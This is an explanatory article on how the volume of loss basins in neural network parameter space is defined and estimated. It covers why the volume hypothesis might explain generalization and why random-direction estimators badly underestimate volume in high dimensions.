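# Estimating the volume of loss basins in neural networks, and where reasoning from volume fails

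## Parameter space, loss, and the claim that training finds larger basins

A loss basin is the region around a trained neural network, in the space of all its possible parameter settings, where its error on the training data stays low. A large network can fit its training data in a vast number of ways, some of which fail badly on new data. Researchers estimate basin volumes mainly to understand why ordinary training almost never finds the settings that fail. According to the volume hypothesis, the settings that work well on new data take up far more of the space, so training is far more likely to end at one of them.

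### A network as a point

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. The function it computes depends on its parameters, the weights and biases, which are real numbers. For a fixed architecture, a list of n numbers specifies the network completely. That list is a point θ in an n-dimensional space called parameter space. The smallest networks in this literature have a few thousand parameters, and large language models have billions.

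Training loss measures how badly a point fits the training data. The standard loss for a classifier, as Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, write it, is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} -\log p_\theta(x,y)$$

where D is the training set and p_θ(x,y) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y for the input x. A network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.105. As those probabilities approach 1, the loss approaches 0.

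The loss can be pictured as a height at each point in parameter space, which is why people talk about a loss landscape. A minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss. Researchers often use "minimum" loosely for any point where training has brought the loss close to zero.

Gradient descent starts from random parameters, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. This takes less computation and makes the path noisy.

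Low training loss is a means to generalization, which is good performance on new data from the same source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distinguish the error on the training sample, which a learning algorithm can compute, from the true risk, the probability of misclassifying a new example. Nobody can compute the true risk directly, so experimenters estimate it from test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training.

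The Hessian, the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the shape of the landscape near a minimum. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. A move of length r along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λr², so the loss rises steeply where λ is large and barely changes where λ is close to zero. A minimum as a whole counts as flat if the parameters can move a fair distance in most directions before the loss rises much, and as sharp if a small move makes the fit much worse.

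Interest in flatness predates deep learning, and in *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) argued that a flat minimum corresponds to a simple network with low expected overfitting. They reasoned from minimum description length that weights that need less precision take fewer bits to write down.

### Many solutions, some of them bad

An over-parameterized network has more parameters than training examples. Many parameter settings can therefore fit the examples, just as two equations in five unknowns can have many solutions. Two such settings can produce different outputs for every input outside the training set.

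Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network can have enough freedom to fit even random labels. They trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. When they replaced the labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings, training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance level.

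Classical learning theory guarantees good generalization when the class of available functions is too limited to fit arbitrary labels. It gives no useful guarantee for a class that can fit random labels. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, good generalization by such a class does not contradict the theory, which does not imply that the class must generalize badly. But the theory does not explain why the class generalizes well.

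The random-label networks don't fit the true labels, so they leave open whether the original problem has bad solutions. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, found some by adding attacking data to the training set. Huang and colleagues later found them with a similar method, rewarding wrong answers on extra examples. Solutions found this way are now known as poisoned minima. On a toy problem with two interleaved spirals, Huang and colleagues recorded the path of an SGD run and searched for bad solutions from points all along it. They found them near every point they tried, so the bad solutions are not confined to remote parts of parameter space that training never visits. These solutions fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where coin-flipping would score 50%. The SGD run ended at 98.5%.

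Spare parameters alone don't make a model generalize, either. Huang and colleagues also trained a network with 269,722 parameters and a linear model with 298,369 on CIFAR-10. Both fit the training images perfectly, but the network classified 92% of the test images correctly and the linear model 49%.

The prevailing explanation is that gradient-based training has an implicit bias toward solutions that generalize, even though no term in the loss favors them. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys attempts to characterize this bias. It is well understood in linear models, where SGD converges to a solution with small weights, but the theory for deep networks is much less complete.

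Wu and colleagues looked to the loss landscape, rather than the noise in SGD, to explain why training finds good solutions. They trained three small networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, once with SGD and once with the exact gradient over the full training set. SGD did better by at most 1.5 percentage points, far too little to account for the gap between good solutions and ones at chance. This is decent evidence against the noise in SGD as the main cause, but it doesn't test for a bias in gradient descent itself, since both methods use it.

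They concluded that good minima have overwhelmingly larger basins of attraction, where a minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training leads to it. Taken alone, this nearly restates what needs explaining, because if the starting point is uniformly random, the share of runs that end at good minima equals the share of volume in their basins of attraction. A volume can explain the result only if it can be measured without running the training, as the size of the low-loss region can, for example.

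### Three claims under one name

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2023) proposed the volume hypothesis as an alternative to the implicit bias of gradient descent and tested it with gradient-free methods, including random guessing. The name has since been used for at least three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The strongest version of the claim is that training samples solutions in proportion to volume everywhere in parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, express this in Bayesian terms: the probability density of ending at θ is proportional to ρ(θ)exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the density from which the initial parameters are drawn and L is the loss. Training would then be equally likely to end near any two points with equal loss and equal initial density.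 Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, and a bowl-shaped loss shows why. Under gradient descent, the coordinate along a direction with curvature λ shrinks like exp(−λt) over time t. Take two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.01, and a cloud of starting points that is equally wide in both. By t = 10, the cloud has shrunk to 0.00005 of its original width in the steep direction and to 0.9 in the flat one. It is now about 20,000 times wider in the flat direction than in the steep one, whereas a sample weighted by exp(−L) alone would be only 10 times wider.

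Smith and Le (2017) showed in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD would behave like a Bayesian sampler if its gradient noise were constant over time and equal in all directions. It would then pick each minimum with probability proportional to its Bayesian evidence, which depends on width as well as depth. Real SGD noise, however, is stronger in the steep directions. A variant of SGD adds noise of the required kind, but it needs unrealistically long runs to produce a fair sample.

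A coarser form of the sampling claim has held up better. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) treated all parameter settings that give the same labels on a test set as one function. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, counted how often each function came up, and compared the counts with each function's share of randomly drawn parameters that fit the training data perfectly. The counts and shares correlated closely, even though the shares varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. This evidence is weakened by their method of estimating the shares, an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

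Scherlis and Belrose themselves favour a claim about proportionality *between* basins only. How training distributes itself inside a basin no longer matters, as long as the total probability of ending in each basin follows its volume. They also give a softer version that makes clear what is at stake. Let A and B be two regions of low training loss, say one that generalizes and one that doesn't, and let μ₀(A) be the probability that random initial parameters already lie in A. Then

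$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log\frac{\bar f(A)}{\bar f(B)}$$

where P is the probability of ending in a region and f̄ is the factor by which training has raised the average probability density there. This is an identity, true whatever the optimizer does. Before training, f̄ is 1 everywhere and the last term is zero. The softer claim is that even after training the first term, the volume ratio, is bigger than the second. An optimizer may then have its own preferences, provided they are too weak to overturn the difference in volume.

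The remaining claim, roughly as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) state it in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, is that among all weights with zero training error, those that generalize well take up a large volume. A network picked at random from the zero-error weights will therefore probably generalize well. This claim doesn't involve training or basins.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a theorem that supports this last claim. It concerns a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly at random, within fixed bounds, from those that fit m training examples to within a small tolerance. If a smaller network of width w and depth d would explain the data, then with high probability the random network's error rate on new inputs is at most about wdWD/m, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound grows linearly with W, much more slowly than the number of weights,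 which is about W²D. The bound holds because the small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of slightly different ways, which together fill far more volume than the solutions that generalize badly.

The argument depends heavily on the supposition about the smaller network. Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that explanations from simplicity tend to rely on an unacknowledged assumption about the world. Here, at least, the assumption is explicit, since the data must really have a compact explanation. Pakman and colleagues similarly worry that volume is a poor foundation for a theory, because generalization depends on the test data as well as on the landscape. They would rather start from the architecture's bias toward simple functions and treat the volumes as a consequence.

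Volume can explain why trained networks generalize only if most of the parameter volume that fits the training data generalizes well and training finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. Either condition can fail while the other holds. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) similarly distinguish the hypothesis that flat minima generalize better from the hypothesis that gradient descent favours large ones. With very small training sets, they found large minima that generalize badly. Gradient descent could also find networks that generalize better than a random choice among those that fit the data. Pakman and colleagues observed this in small networks, though the advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

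### What a million dimensions do to a small difference

In pictures of loss landscapes, good basins look wider than bad ones, but not dramatically so. The case for volume rests on what happens to that modest difference in high dimension. Stretch a region by a factor c in every direction, and its volume grows by cⁿ. Doubling the side of a square multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the side of a cube multiplies its volume by 8. As Fan and colleagues note, a minimum that is twice as wide along every one of n parameters has 2ⁿ times the volume. (By the ½λr² rule, twice the width means a quarter of the curvature.)

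For the network with 269,722 parameters, doubling a basin's width in every direction multiplies its volume by 2ⁿ, which has more than 81,000 digits. Even 1% more width in every direction multiplies the volume by about 10^1,166. Two basins whose volumes differ by 10,000 orders of magnitude need only differ in width by about 9%.

These figures assume that the extra width is in every direction. If one basin is twice as wide as another in just 100 directions and equally wide in the rest, its volume is larger by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, which is still large but far smaller than those figures. Fan and colleagues stress that the chance of ending at a good solution depends on the total volume of good solutions, so the number of basins matters too. If one flat basin is 10^400 times larger than each of 10^500 sharp ones, the sharp basins together still have 10^100 times its volume.

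Researchers work with the logarithms of these volumes because double-precision arithmetic cannot hold a number above about 10^308, and a 1% change in width already changes the volume by a far larger factor. Logarithms turn the factor cⁿ into n log c and a ratio of volumes into a difference. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance that randomly initialized parameters land in the region around Pythia 31M, a small language model, where predictions stay almost identical to the trained model's. Their estimate is about one in 10^360,000,000, and its base-ten logarithm, −3.6 × 10⁸, is easy to store and compare.

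If training chose between two basins in proportion to their volume, a difference of 20 in the base-ten logarithm of volume would make the larger basin 10^20 times as likely to be chosen. The choice would then be practically certain, and a difference of 10,000 would not change it, so only the sign of the difference matters at this scale. But for a network of 269,722 parameters, an estimator that misjudges every width by 1% is off by more than 1,000 in the logarithm, which is enough to get the sign wrong.

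## What counts as a basin

Researchers call several different regions around a solution its basin, and around a single point one of them can have zero volume while another has infinite volume. A network with two parameters is enough to show it. Let the network multiply its input by a and then by b, and train it on one example, with input 1 and target 1, using the squared error:

$$L(a,b) = (ab-1)^2$$

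The loss is zero wherever ab = 1. These points form a hyperbola, with one branch where both parameters are positive and one where both are negative. The solution (1,1) lies on the positive branch.

### Where descent ends up

A basin of attraction can be defined for a single minimum or for a whole set A of parameter settings. Lindner and Hellmann (2018), in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, count a starting point as part of the basin of A if every point that its path keeps returning arbitrarily close to lies in A. Applying this definition requires choosing a training rule and a target set.

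The simplest rule is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For the two-parameter network it reads

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -2b(ab-1), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -2a(ab-1)$$

If we multiply the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b and then subtract, the right-hand sides cancel, so a² − b² stays constant during the run. It equals 0 at (1,1), and the starting points that reach (1,1) are exactly those on the ray a = b > 0. A ray has no area, so the basin of attraction of (1,1) has zero area.

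If the target is the whole positive branch, the basin is half the plane. Adding the two equations gives d(a+b)/dt = −2(ab−1)(a+b), so a+b never changes sign, and every start with a+b > 0 ends on the positive branch.

A single point in a valley of solutions therefore has no attraction volume worth measuring, so researchers have to group solutions first. Pavlovskaia, Tu and Zhu (2014), in *Mapping Energy Landscapes of Non-Convex Learning Problems*, divided the parameter space of clustering models into basins according to the minimum that gradient descent reached. Because flat-bottomed basins can produce many false minima, the researchers merged two minima if they were close together or had no barrier on the straight line between them. This rule can split a curved valley into separate basins. The points (1,1) and (10, 0.1) lie on the same branch, but the loss halfway along the line between them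 is about 4.1, so the rule would count them as separate unless the search also found enough solutions in between. Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019), in *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error*, cite an argument for a looser rule, under which minima joined by any flat region belong to one basin. That rule raises the question of whether trained networks have separate basins at all.

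The size of a basin of attraction measures how likely training is to end there. If the basin is large, its size is easy to estimate by starting N runs at random and counting the share b that end in it. Lindner and Hellmann note that the standard error is about √(b(1−b)/N), whatever the number of parameters. A thousand runs would put the half-plane's share at about 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but no feasible number of runs would find a basin with a share of 10^−100.

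### Where the loss stays low

A basin can be defined by a loss threshold, without reference to training. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) takes the largest connected set that contains the minimum θ and in which the loss stays below L(θ) + ε. The paper calls the volume of this set the volume ε-flatness, and uses it to formalize Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description of a flat minimum as a large connected region of nearly constant error.

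With a threshold of 0.01, the connected sublevel set around (1,1) is the strip where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and both parameters are positive. The strip is 0.2/a wide at a given a, so its area between a = 1 and a = A is 0.2 ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs. The set can also change abruptly with the threshold. The loss at the origin is 1, and once the threshold exceeds 1, the strips around the two branches of ab = 1 join into one set.

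A star domain is easier to work with. It contains only the points that a straight line from the anchor can reach without crossing the threshold. Huang and colleagues described a basin as the low-loss points "in a neighborhood of the minimizer", without defining the neighborhood. Scherlis and Belrose showed that the method Huang and colleagues used measures the largest star domain.

In the example, straight lines from (1,1) soon leave the strip because it bends. Along the direction tangent to the valley, the radius is 0.45. Slightly to either side of that direction, a line can stay in the strip for longer, but never further than about 1.18. Straight up the slope, the radius is only 0.07. The region these lines cover has an area of about 0.24, although the strip is infinite. This definition suits computation because the radius in each direction describes the region completely, and finding a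 radius only takes loss evaluations along a line. However, it leaves out everything around the bend, no matter how good the solutions there are.

The size of either region is a measure of robustness, or how far the weights can move before the fit is lost. If size is measured under the distribution of initial weights, it is also the probability that random initial weights land in the region. For example, if a and b are drawn from a standard normal distribution, they land in the strip around the positive branch about 1.3% of the time, even though the strip is infinitely large.

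None of this determines the size of the basin of attraction. A narrow pit at the bottom of a wide funnel attracts starting points from far away, but its low-loss region is tiny. Wu and colleagues' claim that good minima attract more starting points is about the basin of attraction, so evidence about low-loss volume supports it only if minima with larger low-loss regions also tend to have larger basins of attraction. Scherlis and Belrose reserve "basin" for the entire region that flows toward low loss, and call what they measure local volume. As future work, they suggest measuring the region around an initialization that leads to a given final behaviour, which would correspond almost exactly to the probability that SGD produces that behaviour.

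Some evidence suggests that descent near a solution carries information that the height of the loss does not. In *Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Horoi, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained 108 image classifiers, moved each one away from its solution in random directions, and retrained it from there with the original optimizer. They then used simple classifiers to predict which of five groups, ranked by test loss, each network belonged to. These classifiers were right 39.2% of the time when given the training loss and accuracy recorded during retraining, and 31.8% of the time when given the same quantities at randomly displaced points without retraining. Chance would be 20%. The advantage of retraining is modest, since the standard errors are about four points.

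### Where behaviour stays the same

Because equal training loss doesn't guarantee equal behaviour, Scherlis and Belrose prefer to draw the region by behaviour. They compare the anchor's predictions with those of a nearby network using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the anchor gives each possible output y the probability p(y) and the other network gives it q(y), the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

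The KL divergence between two networks' predictions is zero when the predictions agree and positive otherwise. Scherlis and Belrose average it over a set of inputs and define the basin as the largest star domain in which the average stays below a threshold, usually 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For example, if the anchor answers a yes-or-no question with 90% confidence, a network that gives the same answer with 85% confidence is slightly over the threshold on that question.

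The change makes little difference for the two-parameter network. If we treat the network's output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the divergence from (1,1) is (ab−1)²/2, so the region has the same shape as before. The change makes a larger difference if the network has a third parameter c that multiplies a second input, and that input is zero in the training example. The training loss then doesn't depend on c, so the low-loss region extends infinitely in the c direction. On inputs where the second value isn't zero, c does change the output, so a behavioural region measured on such inputs has a finite extent in that direction.

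The divergence can be computed without correct labels and is always zero at the anchor, so the region can be used for networks that haven't finished training. For example, the point (1, 0.8) has a loss of 0.04, which is above an absolute threshold of 0.01. It therefore has no low-loss region around it, but it does have a region of similar behaviour.

The size of the behavioural region can be measured as the probability that weights drawn at random from the initialization distribution fall inside it, as in the estimate for Pythia 31M. Scherlis and Belrose interpret the negative logarithm of this probability as the amount of information in the network. The region's size is less closely related to the training loss, because the region excludes networks that fit the training data equally well but behave differently, and those networks count toward the total volume of good solutions.

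### Finite steps and other optimizers

Real training takes steps of finite size, which changes the basins of attraction but not the low-loss regions. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, Liang and Montúfar (2025) derived exactly which starting points converge for the loss (ab−1)²/2. This is half the example's loss, a difference that only rescales the learning rate. For (ab−1)² with a learning rate of 0.1, their formula gives an ellipse with an area of about 62.5. Apart from a set of zero area, the starting points that reach a solution are those inside the ellipse. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the ellipse's area. Under gradient flow, almost every starting point in the infinite plane converges.

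Inside the ellipse, the rule about the sign of a+b fails as well. One step multiplies a+b by 1 − 0.2(ab−1), which is negative when ab is greater than 6. A run that starts at (2.6, 2.6) jumps to about (−0.4, −0.4) and ends at (−1,−1), although gradient flow would have taken it to (1,1). The learning rate also determines which solutions attract nearby runs. At 0.1, solutions with a² + b² above 10 are too steep for nearby runs to settle there, and the starting points that do reach them have zero total area. One such solution is (10, 0.1), even though it computes the same function as (1,1).

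Liang and Montúfar prove that any patch of starting points near the edge of the ellipse, however small, leads to solutions with the full range of sharpness that the learning rate permits, so it is practically impossible to predict which solution a run there will reach. When they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the edge became fractal. In one such case they estimated its dimension at 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. They saw similar fractal patterns in a two-dimensional slice of the parameter space of a small ReLU network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10.

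Physicists met the same problem earlier when studying how particles settle into arrangements of minimal energy. In *Visualizing Basins of Attraction for Different Minimization Algorithms*, Asenjo, Stevenson and colleagues (2013) ran several optimizers from 170,607 starting arrangements of three particles, on a landscape with four minima. Their reference was steepest descent with very small steps. Its paths solve a first-order differential equation, so they cannot cross, which keeps its basins from interpenetrating. FIRE, an optimizer that builds up momentum, ended at a different minimum from the reference for 4% to 11% of the starts, depending on its maximum step. BFGS, which approximates the Hessian, did so for 23%.

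The 2024 paper *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal* accurately traced the descent paths of eight particles and found regular basins. Fast optimizers made these basins look fractal by assigning many starting points to the wrong minimum. FIRE found the correct minimum about 70% of the time, and L-BFGS, a version of BFGS that needs less memory, about 40%.

These discrepancies are errors for physicists who want to divide up an energy landscape, but someone asking why a network generalizes needs the basin of the optimizer actually in use. Changing the optimizer may affect the statistics of basin volumes less than it affects individual basins. In *Basin-volume distributions in monodisperse particle packings* (2026), FIRE and steepest descent could lead from the same starting point to different basins, but the distributions of basin volumes agreed within counting error.

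There is less evidence of this kind for neural networks, and it is mixed. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) tested small networks that learn to imitate another network. More of them reached the global minimum when the output weights learned faster than the rest, and fewer did when the biases of the hidden neurons learned faster. Replacing gradient flow with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, did not raise the share that reached the minimum.

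### When training is random

Because SGD chooses batches at random, runs from the same starting point can reach different solutions, so a point belongs to a basin of attraction with some probability. Lindner and Hellmann describe this probability with a committor function, the chance that a run from x reaches a set A before a rival set B. The natural boundary is the set of points where this chance is one half. *Geometric early warning indicator from stochastic separatrix structure* (2026) applies the idea to an ecosystem with two stable states and notes that this boundary need not pass through the saddle point between them.

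If the noise never stops, a run can leave A after entering it, so whether it is in A depends on when we check. Lindner and Hellmann handle this by stopping each run at a random time and checking whether it is in A. They define the size of the basin as the probability that it is, averaged over the starting distribution. As before, we can estimate this by counting the fraction of runs that end in A. For well-behaved systems without noise, their definition approaches the ordinary basin as the stopping times get longer. It suits neural networks because every training run stops at some point.

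Noise can also systematically shift where a run ends. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied a network that multiplies its input by u and then by w, trained on targets equal to the input plus random error. If the inputs have variance 1, the average loss over the data is (uw−1)² plus a constant, which gives the same valley as in the earlier example. Gradient descent without noise keeps u² − w² constant. The batch noise of SGD makes this difference decay to zero, so the run drifts along the valley until the two weights have equal size. If the experimenter instead adds noise of equal strength in every direction, the run wanders off along the valley.

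In the continuous-time approximation that Ziyin and colleagues use, batch noise pushes only along the gradient, and u+w still cannot change sign. With weak noise, SGD should therefore end up fluctuating around (1,1) from nearly every starting point in the half-plane, even though that point's basin of attraction had zero area under gradient flow. The low-loss region is the same with or without the noise. The effect depends on the random errors in the targets, because with a single training example every batch is identical and there is no batch noise. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the analysis to a wider class of symmetries and suggests that SGD can converge to solutions that don't depend on the starting point, while those of gradient descent depend on it strongly.

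A training run may also pass through several basins before it settles. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), a position paper, argues that much of the optimizer's influence comes in a short early stage when training jumps from one basin to another. An indirect statistical measure in *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML* (2026) suggests that these jumps are more frequent at larger learning rates in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

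### Basins without an interior

In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, Ly and Gong (2025) argue that basins of attraction in deep learning are riddled, which is the most extreme claim about their shape. A basin is riddled if every ball around every point in it, however small, contains a positive volume of starting points that end up somewhere else.

Ly and Gong's clearest example of a basin boundary that isn't smooth comes from a network with two hidden neurons and four weights, trained by gradient descent without noise at the large learning rate of 2.7. Most runs end with the two neurons either identical or negatives of each other. They measured the chance that two starting points a distance ε apart lead to different outcomes. With a smooth boundary, this chance falls in proportion to ε. Here it fell as ε^0.08, so halving the chance would require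 starting points nearly 6,000 times closer together.

They then trained about 500,000 larger networks. In their main example, an image classifier learning handwritten digits with 50% label noise, the exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude of ε. Changing a starting weight by its last bit altered the destination in 47.7% of pairs. This is strong evidence of extreme sensitivity, but for networks of this size it is only consistent with riddling, because no experiment can test differences smaller than the machine's precision.

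Whether two starting points share a basin also depends on how the destination is defined. Ly and Gong defined it by which neurons in the last hidden layer had died out, and found that a grid of 65,025 starting points led to 1,772 different destinations. The trained networks' predictions were much more alike. Networks from neighbouring starting points disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs, although this figure did not shrink as the starting points moved closer together. Smaller learning rates made the outcomes reproducible but worsened training performance.

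A riddled basin has a volume, which can still be estimated by counting how many random runs end in it. But no ball fits inside the basin, so its volume can't be measured by moving outward from a point until training ends somewhere else. Low-loss regions don't have this problem because the loss is continuous. Any network strictly below the threshold has a small ball around it that is also below, so the radius is positive in every direction.

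## Estimating volume from distances in random directions

The radius of a star domain in every direction determines its volume exactly. Let u be a unit vector and r(u) the radius in that direction, and cut the domain into thin cones whose tips meet at the anchor. The cross-section of a cone at distance s from its tip grows like s^(n−1), so a cone of length r(u) has r(u)ⁿ times the volume of the same cone cut off at length 1. The cones of length 1 make up the unit ball, the set of points within distance 1 of the anchor. Therefore

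$$V = \omega_n\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[r(u)^n\big], \qquad \omega_n = \frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma(1+n/2)}$$

where ω_n is the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions, Γ is the gamma function, and the average gives every direction equal weight. For the two-parameter network with anchor (1,1), ω₂ is π and r² averages about 0.077, which gives the area of 0.24 found earlier.

### The procedure and its cost

Huang and colleagues estimated this average by sampling. They set the loss threshold at 0.1 and measured the radius in 3,000 random directions around each solution. The procedure has four steps:

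1. Draw n independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide the list by its length as a vector. The result is a unit vector u, with every direction equally likely.
2. Evaluate the loss at points θ + tu to find the distance t at which it first crosses the threshold. Scherlis and Belrose do this by binary search. They start from an interval with its near end inside the region and its far end outside, test the midpoint, keep the half that contains a crossing, and repeat.
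3. Store the logarithm ℓ = n ln r(u), since r(u)ⁿ itself is usually too large or too small for the computer.
4. After k directions, combine the stored values into the logarithm of their average:

$$\ln \hat V = \ln\omega_n + \ell_{\max} + \ln\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\ell_i-\ell_{\max}}\Big)$$

Subtracting the largest value ℓ_max before taking exponentials prevents overflow. The unit ball's volume is about 10^−566,000 for a network with 269,722 parameters, but it depends only on the number of parameters, so it cancels when we compare two networks of the same size.

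The method uses only forward passes, which compute the network's outputs and their loss, so it needs no gradients. For each volume, Fan and colleagues used 500 directions with 100 loss evaluations per direction, for a total of 50,000 forward passes over the dataset. A training step also needs a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so estimating one volume takes about as much computation as 17,000 rounds of training on the same data. For convolutional networks, they skipped the measurement on the full dataset because it required too much computation.

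The radius has to be precise because a small relative error in r is multiplied by n in the logarithm of the volume. With 269,722 parameters, getting the volume right to within a factor of ten requires knowing the radius to within about one part in 120,000. Binary search achieves this with seventeen halvings of an interval as long as the radius. Testing a hundred evenly spaced points would leave an error of around 1%, which is far too large. Fan and colleagues got identical volumes for some networks trained from different random seeds, which they attribute to the limited resolution of their search. Binary search can still return a radius that is too long if the loss rises above the threshold and then dips below it again, because the search may settle on a later crossing.

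### Why random directions look alike

The method works well in two dimensions. An ellipse with half-axes of 1 and 10 has an average r² of 10, and 3,000 random directions estimate this average with a standard error of about 4%. In high dimension, the same ratio of axes ruins the estimate because of concentration of measure, which means that a quantity that depends smoothly on many independent random numbers, and not too heavily on any one of them, is almost constant.

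The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1. Consider the share that falls on one half of the coordinates. In two dimensions, that share can easily be anything from 0 to 1. In n dimensions, it averages 1/2 with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n+2)}}$$

which is 0.022 for n = 1,000 and 0.0007 for n = 1,000,000. Almost every random direction therefore splits its length evenly between the two halves. If one half of the coordinates are steep directions and the other half flat, a direction that lies mainly in the flat half is extraordinarily rare.

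An ellipsoid shows what this does to the radius. Near a minimum where the loss is quadratic, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid with radii R₁, …, R_n along its principal axes, and the radius in direction u satisfies

$$\frac{1}{r(u)^2} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i^2}{R_i^2}$$

Each u_i² averages 1/n, so unless a few axes dominate the sum, it stays close to the average of 1/R_i², and r² stays close to the harmonic mean of the R_i². The true volume is ω_n times the product of the radii, so E[rⁿ] equals the nth power of the radii's geometric mean. The harmonic mean is smaller than the geometric mean unless all the radii are equal, and raising both to the nth power turns even a small gap into an enormous one.

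Short radii have far more influence on the harmonic mean than long ones. In terms of the Hessian, R_i² is proportional to 1/λ_i, so a typical sample depends on the trace (the sum of the curvatures), while the volume depends on the determinant (their product). *Hessian and Basin volume*, an introductory LessWrong post, criticizes the estimator because in practice it tracks something close to the trace, which the post considers a poor proxy for the determinant.

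### A thousand dimensions, half of them long

Take an ellipsoid with n = 1,000, in which 500 radii equal 1 and 500 equal 10. The product of the radii is 10^500, so the estimator should return 10^500 times the volume of the unit ball.

The average of 1/R_i² is (1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505. A typical direction therefore has r² ≈ 1.98 and r ≈ 1.41, so rⁿ is about 10^148, which is 352 orders of magnitude too small. The samples cluster around this value, with a standard deviation of only about 9.5 in log₁₀ rⁿ, so plotting them would not reveal the missing volume.

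Sampling more directions improves the estimate very little. With 3,000 directions, the longest radius gives rⁿ ≈ 10^184, and dividing by the number of directions gives an estimate of about 10^181. With a million directions, the estimate rises to about 10^193.

The estimate also changes little when the flat directions get longer. If we lengthen the 500 long radii from 10 to 1,000, the true factor rises from 10^500 to 10^1,500, but the typical sample rises only from 10^148 to 10^151. Even if the long radii were infinite, the typical sample would still be about 10^151. *Hessian and Basin volume* describes how, in that case, the median estimate rises without bound as the number of samples increases.

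The missing volume lies in directions that random sampling practically never draws. If we pick a point uniformly from inside the ellipsoid, about 99% of its squared distance from the centre is along the long axes. The ellipsoid's radius in that direction is about 7.1, so rⁿ is about 10^851. Only about one in 10^351 random directions is like this, so together they contribute about 10^851 × 10^-351 = 10^500 to the average.

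### How many directions would be enough

This is an instance of importance sampling, in which we draw from one distribution to estimate an average under another and correct with weights. Here the experimenter draws directions uniformly, but the volume follows a different distribution, with a density proportional to r(u)ⁿ. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples needed is roughly

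$$k \approx \exp\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)\big)$$

where μ is the distribution we sample from and ν the one we want. With many fewer samples, the estimate almost certainly fails. For the ellipsoid, the KL divergence is about 809 nats, which corresponds to 10^351 directions. Their theorem puts the chance that a million directions recover even half of the true volume below one in 10^40.

They also warn that the variance of the samples is an unreliable test of convergence. For the ellipsoid, the tight cluster around 10^148 would pass that test.

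*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for the estimate to converge to the true volume as the problem grows. For a direction drawn from ν, the distribution that weights directions by their volume, the ratio of rⁿ to its true average must become negligible compared with the number of samples. In the ellipsoid, this ratio is typically around 10^351 but varies by 9.5 orders of magnitude, so 10^351 directions would capture only about half of the volume. Capturing nearly all of it would take about 10^370 directions.

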